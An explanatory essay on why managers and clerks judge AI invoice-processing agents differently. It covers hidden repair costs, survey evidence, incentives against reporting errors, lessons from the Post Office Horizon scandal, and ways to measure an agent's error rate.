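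If a company enters 10,000 invoices a month by hand at five minutes each, the work takes 833 hours. If an agent takes over and staff spend 40 minutes sorting out each of the 300 it fails on, the work falls to 200 hours. The manager is therefore right that the agent saves time, but the clerk is also right that the job has become harder, because the agent now handles the easy invoices that used to fill half the day.

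Neither the manager nor the clerk sees the wrong entries among the 9,700. If 2% are wrong, the agent has made another 194 mistakes that are missing from both the manager's figures and the clerk's complaints.

People can disagree about benchmark scores in the same way. In the accounting test by Benchek and colleagues, the best model met more than half the criteria, but on 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a completely correct result in any attempt. Someone who had to finish those 93 tasks would remember that figure rather than the best model's score.

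Executives may also be reporting their own experience accurately. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 38,375 American adults and found that the time people say AI saves them rises steeply with seniority. The 9% of workers who said it saved them eight hours a week or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved, while 55% of workers didn't use AI regularly. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most ordinary workers disagree with their bosses. The most likely reason is that the bosses are describing their own working day. A director who uses AI to summarise long reports learns little from this about how well an agent matches invoices.

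### Savings and repairs in different budgets

An agent often saves time in one department while correcting its errors takes up time in others. Suppose an agent saves accounts payable 600 hours a month. Because of its errors, buyers spend 90 extra hours finding the right orders, warehouse staff spend 60 recounting deliveries, and the accountants who close the month spend 120 correcting postings. The company still saves 330 hours, but the payables manager reports 600, and the accountants know only about their 120 hours of extra work.

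The result can also be a loss. The company loses time if

share of invoices with an error × time to repair one > time saved per invoice

If the agent saves four minutes per invoice and 3% of invoices need repair, the company saves time overall as long as the average repair takes less than 133 minutes. A clerk can change an account in five minutes, so errors caught early hardly reduce the savings. An error that reaches a supplier and leads to phone calls, a credit note and a new payment may take much longer than 133 minutes to repair.

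Time saved by individuals doesn't always improve the company's results either. *Productivity and efficiency boom, but AI yet to impact firm growth* (McNamara, 2026) describes a survey of 434 Australian accountants and bookkeepers by the software company Access Group. Many reported saving time, but their firms' capacity had not grown to match. Estimates of saved time also deserve caution. In this survey, 37% reported gaining at least half an hour a day, or more than three working weeks a year, but only 26% reported saving a week and a half or more. Unless the questions went to different groups, the second share should be at least as large as the first.

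Executives' optimism can't replace such a calculation. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that management's enthusiasm for AI has no measurable link to productivity. As its title suggests, many executives don't claim large gains.

### The cost of reporting an error

A clerk who reports an agent's mistake usually has to document it, and someone may ask why the same clerk approved 20 similar entries last month. Fixing the entry quietly takes less time and carries less risk. It also leaves the agent's recorded error rate unchanged, so the manager has no reason to improve the agent.

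Pressure to use AI adds to the difference between the two accounts. Cawley reports that bosses now consider AI use in staff appraisals. An employee whose rating depends on using AI well has a reason to mention the hours saved and leave out the hours spent correcting errors. Managers who promised savings have a similar reason not to ask about those corrections.

Staff may also doubt that a report will change anything. In IBM's survey, only 40% of the executives who said an incident had reached senior leaders said their organisation had changed its AI policy in response. Some incidents may not have required a new policy. But if even problems that reach senior leaders often lead to no change, a clerk has little reason to expect that reporting one wrong invoice will lead to one.

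### Whether staff exaggerate

Frontline reports can be biased in the other direction. A clerk who fears losing a job to an agent has a reason to emphasise its failures. In Choi and Xie's survey, 37% of accountants were worried about job stability. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler, companies that automate accounting have been hiring fewer people for traditional accounting work, which suggests that such fears are reasonable. People also tend to remember an invoice that took an afternoon to sort out better than 200 that went through smoothly.

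The title of an October 2026 article by Cawley, *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*, can't be literally true of American workers in general, because Lazer and colleagues found that most of them don't use AI regularly. It might be true of a small group whose job is mainly to correct AI output.

Staff also report good experiences with AI. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, a Gallup report, Kemp (2026) finds that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, although most see no change in mental effort. The practitioners in Workiva's survey were almost as confident as the executives, and the accountants in Choi and Xie's were often positive. If fear for their jobs dominated their answers, these results would be less positive. Frequent users' answers are skewed in AI's favour, though, because people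 who find AI unhelpful tend to stop using it.

Both biases are a bigger problem for a clerk's estimate of the error rate than for a clerk's report of a specific error. Memory and fear can distort a guess such as "The agent gets a tenth of the invoices wrong," but if a clerk says that invoice 10458 is charged to the wrong account, someone can check that in minutes, whatever the clerk's motives.

### The Post Office Horizon case

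The British Post Office shows what can happen when an organisation refuses to check such claims. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office required them to pay the difference if a branch held less cash than Horizon recorded.

Some of the shortfalls were false. In 2015, an operator in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen seemed to freeze, the operator pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so its records showed £24,000 more than the branch had received. All four entries were valid in form, and the error showed only when they were compared with the cash.

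Operators reported discrepancies like this for years. Many later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having the problem. The Post Office generally treated a shortfall as the operator's mistake or theft. Operators repaid money they had never taken, often by using their savings or borrowing. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and some went to prison.

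In December 2019 the High Court ruled on Horizon in *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by about 550 operators. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls, that the original version of the system was "not remotely robust", and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the operator's knowledge. In the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams concluded that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that its data was accurate.

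In the Post Office's defence, its expert witness used totals to calculate that bugs were very unlikely to explain the operators' losses. The judge rejected the calculation. Even a sound average would not have settled an individual case. Suppose a fault creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly branch accounts, leaving 99.99% unaffected. In a network of 12,000 branches, about 14 operators a year would still face a demand for money that was never missing.

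### Staff reports as a control

A report from someone who has counted the cash is a valuable detective control because the evidence comes from outside the software. Horizon's operators made thousands of such reports, but the control failed because of how the Post Office handled them.

It dealt with each branch separately, so a pattern across branches looked like a series of careless or dishonest individuals. A company can avoid this by grouping reports by symptom. If five clerks in different offices each find a duplicated delivery, they have probably found the same fault.

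Operators also couldn't see enough of the system's data to prove their case, while Fujitsu kept internal records of known errors. A person who disputes an AI agent's entry needs access to its audit trail.

The Post Office was also the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor. Its staff had reasons to trust Horizon that were unrelated to the evidence in a given case. A company should not charge anyone for a loss until someone with no stake in the agent's success has checked the disputed entry. The employee may still be wrong, because branches can have real shortfalls and clerks make mistakes too, so the company should check each report against outside evidence.

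Unlike an AI agent, Horizon was conventional software, and engineers could often reproduce a fault by repeating the steps that had caused it. An agent may handle the same invoice correctly the second time, which makes a clerk's complaint harder to confirm. Employers rarely make payables clerks repay a company's losses, so the personal stakes are usually much lower. Few people now claim that AI never makes mistakes, whereas English courts at the time of Horizon presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence against it.

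The most important difference is that staff are less likely to notice some of an agent's errors, which makes their reports less useful. A false shortfall came with a demand for money, so the operator was certain to notice it. Nobody receives such a demand when an agent records an overhaul as a repair expense. Staff reports can therefore reveal wrong payments, missing stock and incorrect wages, but a lack of reports is poor evidence that the accounts are right.

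### Measures both sides could accept

Companies rarely collect the figures that would settle the disagreement, so managers and frontline staff can often only compare impressions. KPMG (2026) found that only 29% of organisations track where their use of AI in finance fails. In its full report (2026), KPMG also found that organisations that formally track AI performance have better results than those that don't. KPMG sells audit and advisory services, so it may benefit from this finding. Tracking also may not be the cause, because well-run companies are probably better at both tracking and using AI.

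Software can compare an agent's draft with the version that a person approved and log every changed field. This captures corrections that staff don't mention, without anyone having to report a colleague or a project. The clerk then picks a cause from a short list, such as a misread document, a record that was already wrong, a missing company rule or a supplier's mistake. Managers who suspect that staff blame the agent for everything can check the log, and staff have evidence when the agent is at fault. Since either side might choose a convenient cause, a second person should classify a sample without seeing the first answer.

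For one week each quarter, staff in every affected department could record the time they spend on rework, including phone calls and work in spreadsheets. Recording it all year would be a burden and might feel like surveillance. The company also needs the same figure from before it deployed the agent, because clerks corrected errors then too.

**Errors by stage.** The company counts where people find each error. In this invented example, the number of invoices is the same in both months:

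| Where someone found the error | Errors before | Errors with agent | Time per repair | Hours before | Hours with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of drafts | 120 | 260 | 5 minutes | 10 | 22 |
| Reconciliation | 40 | 30 | 1 hour | 40 | 30 |
| Complaint by a supplier or employee | 10 | 25 | 3 hours | 30 | 75 |
| Total | 170 | 315 | | 80 | 127 |

A manager could point out that reviewers now catch most errors within minutes, while a clerk who answers the phone could reply that complaints have more than doubled. Both claims are consistent with the table. Errors reported through complaints are the problem to work on first, because they make up 8% of the errors but 59% of the repair time. The agent is still worth having if it saves 600 hours of data entry.

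These counts include only errors that someone found. A rise may mean the agent is making more errors or reviewers are catching more of them, so the company also needs to check a random sample of finished entries against the original documents. For example, managers might believe that 1% of entries are wrong, while staff believe that 10% are. If a check of 400 entries finds 12 errors, the true rate is probably between 2% and 5%, and both groups have to revise their estimates.

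The figures will stay accurate only if nobody's pay depends on them. When Target Canada judged analysts by the share of products in stock, some switched off the function that reported shortages. A payables team with a target for fewer corrections could meet it by approving the agent's drafts unchanged.
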